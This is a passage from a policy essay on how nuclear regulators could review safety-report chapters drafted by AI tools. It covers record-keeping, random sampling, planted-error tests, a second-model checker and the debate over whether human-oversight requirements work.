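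Sampling 30 findings takes 60 hours, which is a lot for one chapter. The agency gets more from that time if it combines the results from many chapters drafted by the same tool. Sampling also keeps engineers in practice. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center points out that environmental reviewers develop judgment by doing the analysis that AI is now taking over, and that the field hasn't worked out how else they will learn it.

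### Keeping a record

The last measure is to record which models, prompts and sources produced a draft and what people then changed. fissionstack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a commentary on the Gordian trial, predicts that an NRC reviewer will one day ask which version of the model wrote a section, whether anyone has changed the tool's settings since, and whether an outsider can verify the reviewing agent's output. It compares this with tracking nuclear material. If inspectors lose track of where the material has been, operations pause or stop until they have re-established control.

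The comparison helps in deciding when to stop, but it can be taken too far. Missing uranium could be dangerous, whereas a correct chapter doesn't become dangerous because its log is missing. Without the log, however, nobody can tell which other chapters came from a faulty setting.

Appendix B already requires inspection records to identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result and any action taken on a deficiency. The British planning tool goes further by linking each AI suggestion to the officer's choice and to a fingerprint of the final file. An agency should save model outputs as well as version numbers, because a model can give a different answer on the next run and vendors retire old models.

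Logs are inexpensive, but they help catch errors only if someone reads them. They are mainly useful because an inspector or a court can check them to see whether reviewers ever disagreed with the AI, which the government could not show in the case of the cancelled humanities grants. Publishing the logs would also give the public that information before a lawsuit. Agencies may resist this, because opponents of a project can use the logs against them.

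### Does requiring a human make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do most of what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human overseer, who also takes the blame when the tool fails.

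Karanicolas (2024) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. He calls having a human in the loop "unsatisfactory" because human review isn't always meaningful. He recommends auditing systems after a pilot and deciding in advance how to retire those that fail.

The usual reply is that banning such tools would sacrifice real benefits, such as catching the inconsistencies that Gordian flagged in its source documents. Staff at an agency that refused all AI would also still make errors, which the agency rarely measures.

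This reply is a good argument against a ban, but Green doesn't propose banning every tool. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review that justification before they adopt the tool. An agency can gather that evidence with planted errors and random samples. It has a good answer to Green if its engineers catch most of the serious planted errors, but however many people sign, his criticism applies in full if the agency has never measured this.

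Collecting the evidence Green demands takes time, during which the agency can't use a tool that may be better than its current practice. A reasonable compromise is to start with tasks where mistakes are easy to see and correct. Schramm similarly advises environmental reviewers not to use an output unless they can explain how it was generated, verify its sources independently and defend it in public.

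### Reviewing one safety chapter

The procedure below applies these measures to the worked example's chapter, which an AI tool drafts from the applicant's files. The four people involved are a coordinator, a lead engineer, a second engineer and the signatory. In the last column, "tested" means someone has measured the effect in an experiment, usually on much shorter tasks.

| Step | Who sees what | What goes on record | What stops the process | Status |
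|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt | The coordinator sees the application, the original test data and the applicant's list of AI tools | File fingerprints, current guidance, model versions | No original data for a safety limit | Records: borrowed from nuclear quality rules. AI disclosure: untested |
| 2. First judgment | The lead engineer sees the source files but no draft | A list of required topics and the 30 limits, worked out from the data | The data don't settle a limit | Judging first: tested. Separate calculation: borrowed from design checking |
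| 3. Draft | The drafting AI sees the source files but not the engineer's notes. A plain program checks citations and numbers | The draft, prompts, gap markers and conflicts | A gap or conflict that affects a safety limit | Tested on one research reactor, with no count of missed errors |
| 4. Planting | The coordinator puts 20 errors into a review copy | A sealed list of the errors | The coordinator can't match the tool's known mistakes | Borrowed from airport screening |
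| 5. AI check | Another developer's model sees the source files, then the review copy, and argues for refusal | Each objection and the passage behind it | The checker accepts most of the drafter's past errors | Different model: tested. Arguing for refusal: untested in permitting |
| 6. Full reading | The lead engineer reads the whole review copy, then opens the AI's objections | Errors found before and after seeing the objections | More than 4 planted errors get past both | Untested in this combination |
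| 7. Sample | The second engineer sees 30 random questions and the source files, but no draft | Each answer and its source | A wrong finding that could affect the decision | Borrowed from auditing |
| 8. Signature | The signatory sees the corrected chapter, the disputes, the case for refusal and the source files | What the signatory read and decided | A planted error in the final file, or a missing log | Borrowed from inspection rules; untested for AI drafts |

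Two errors from the Idaho study show how the steps work together. If the draft gives the wrong leakage limit, the lead engineer will see the mismatch as soon as they open it, because they already have the right limit on file from step 2. If the draft leaves out the snow loads, the list of topics will show the omission. Both catches depend on the engineer having done this work before reading the draft, so I would cut almost any other step first.

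The engineer reads the chapter before seeing the AI's objections because a list of flags encourages people to look only at what is flagged. Recording the two rounds separately also shows what the AI check adds. If it adds almost nothing after ten chapters, the agency can drop it and use the hours to review a larger sample.

The limit of four missed errors in step 6 is a choice, and an agency can calculate its effects. An engineer and AI who together catch 90 per cent of planted errors on average will pass about 96 per cent of the time, while a pair that catches 60 per cent will pass about 5 per cent of the time. A pair that catches 80 per cent, which may be quite good for conceptual errors, would fail more than a third of the time. The agency would then need to plant more errors or lower the pass standard to avoid stopping good reviews by chance.

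In step 7, the coordinator first removes the planted errors and the engineers correct the real ones, so the sample tests the text the signatory will receive. The second engineer gets questions such as "How long does the valve take to close?" without the draft's answers. Two competent engineers can disagree about findings that are matters of judgment, such as whether a margin is adequate. Such a disagreement goes to the signatory with both sets of reasons, and stops the process only if it could change the decision or a condition of the permit.

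The signature could be modelled on the *hold points* that Appendix B allows for, which are places in an inspection plan beyond which work can't proceed until a named representative agrees. The software would block release of the chapter until the coordinator had confirmed that none of the planted errors remained and the signatory had stated what they had read. The signatory should read all 30 limits and every unresolved dispute, and trace a few findings of their own choosing back to the data.

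In an invented but plausible example, the coordinator needs 20 hours, the lead engineer 110, the second engineer 60 and the signatory 10. The total is 200 hours, compared with 80 for the hurried review and 740 for writing the chapter by hand. If the sample reveals a serious error, the engineers must also work out the other 120 findings, which brings the total to 440. An agency could not do this for every chapter of every application, but it could run the full procedure on chapters that set safety limits and on a random few of the rest.

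None of these steps would catch a problem that the applicant left out of the files, such as a failed valve test. It would probably come to light only if an inspector visited the test site or an employee spoke up.

When a step stops the process, the cause of the error needs to be found as well as the sentence corrected. Appendix B requires applicants to find the cause of serious quality problems and prevent them from happening again. If the second engineer finds that the draft took a value from guidance for another type of reactor, the coordinator should use the logs to find every other chapter that the tool drafted with the same search settings, including those already signed.
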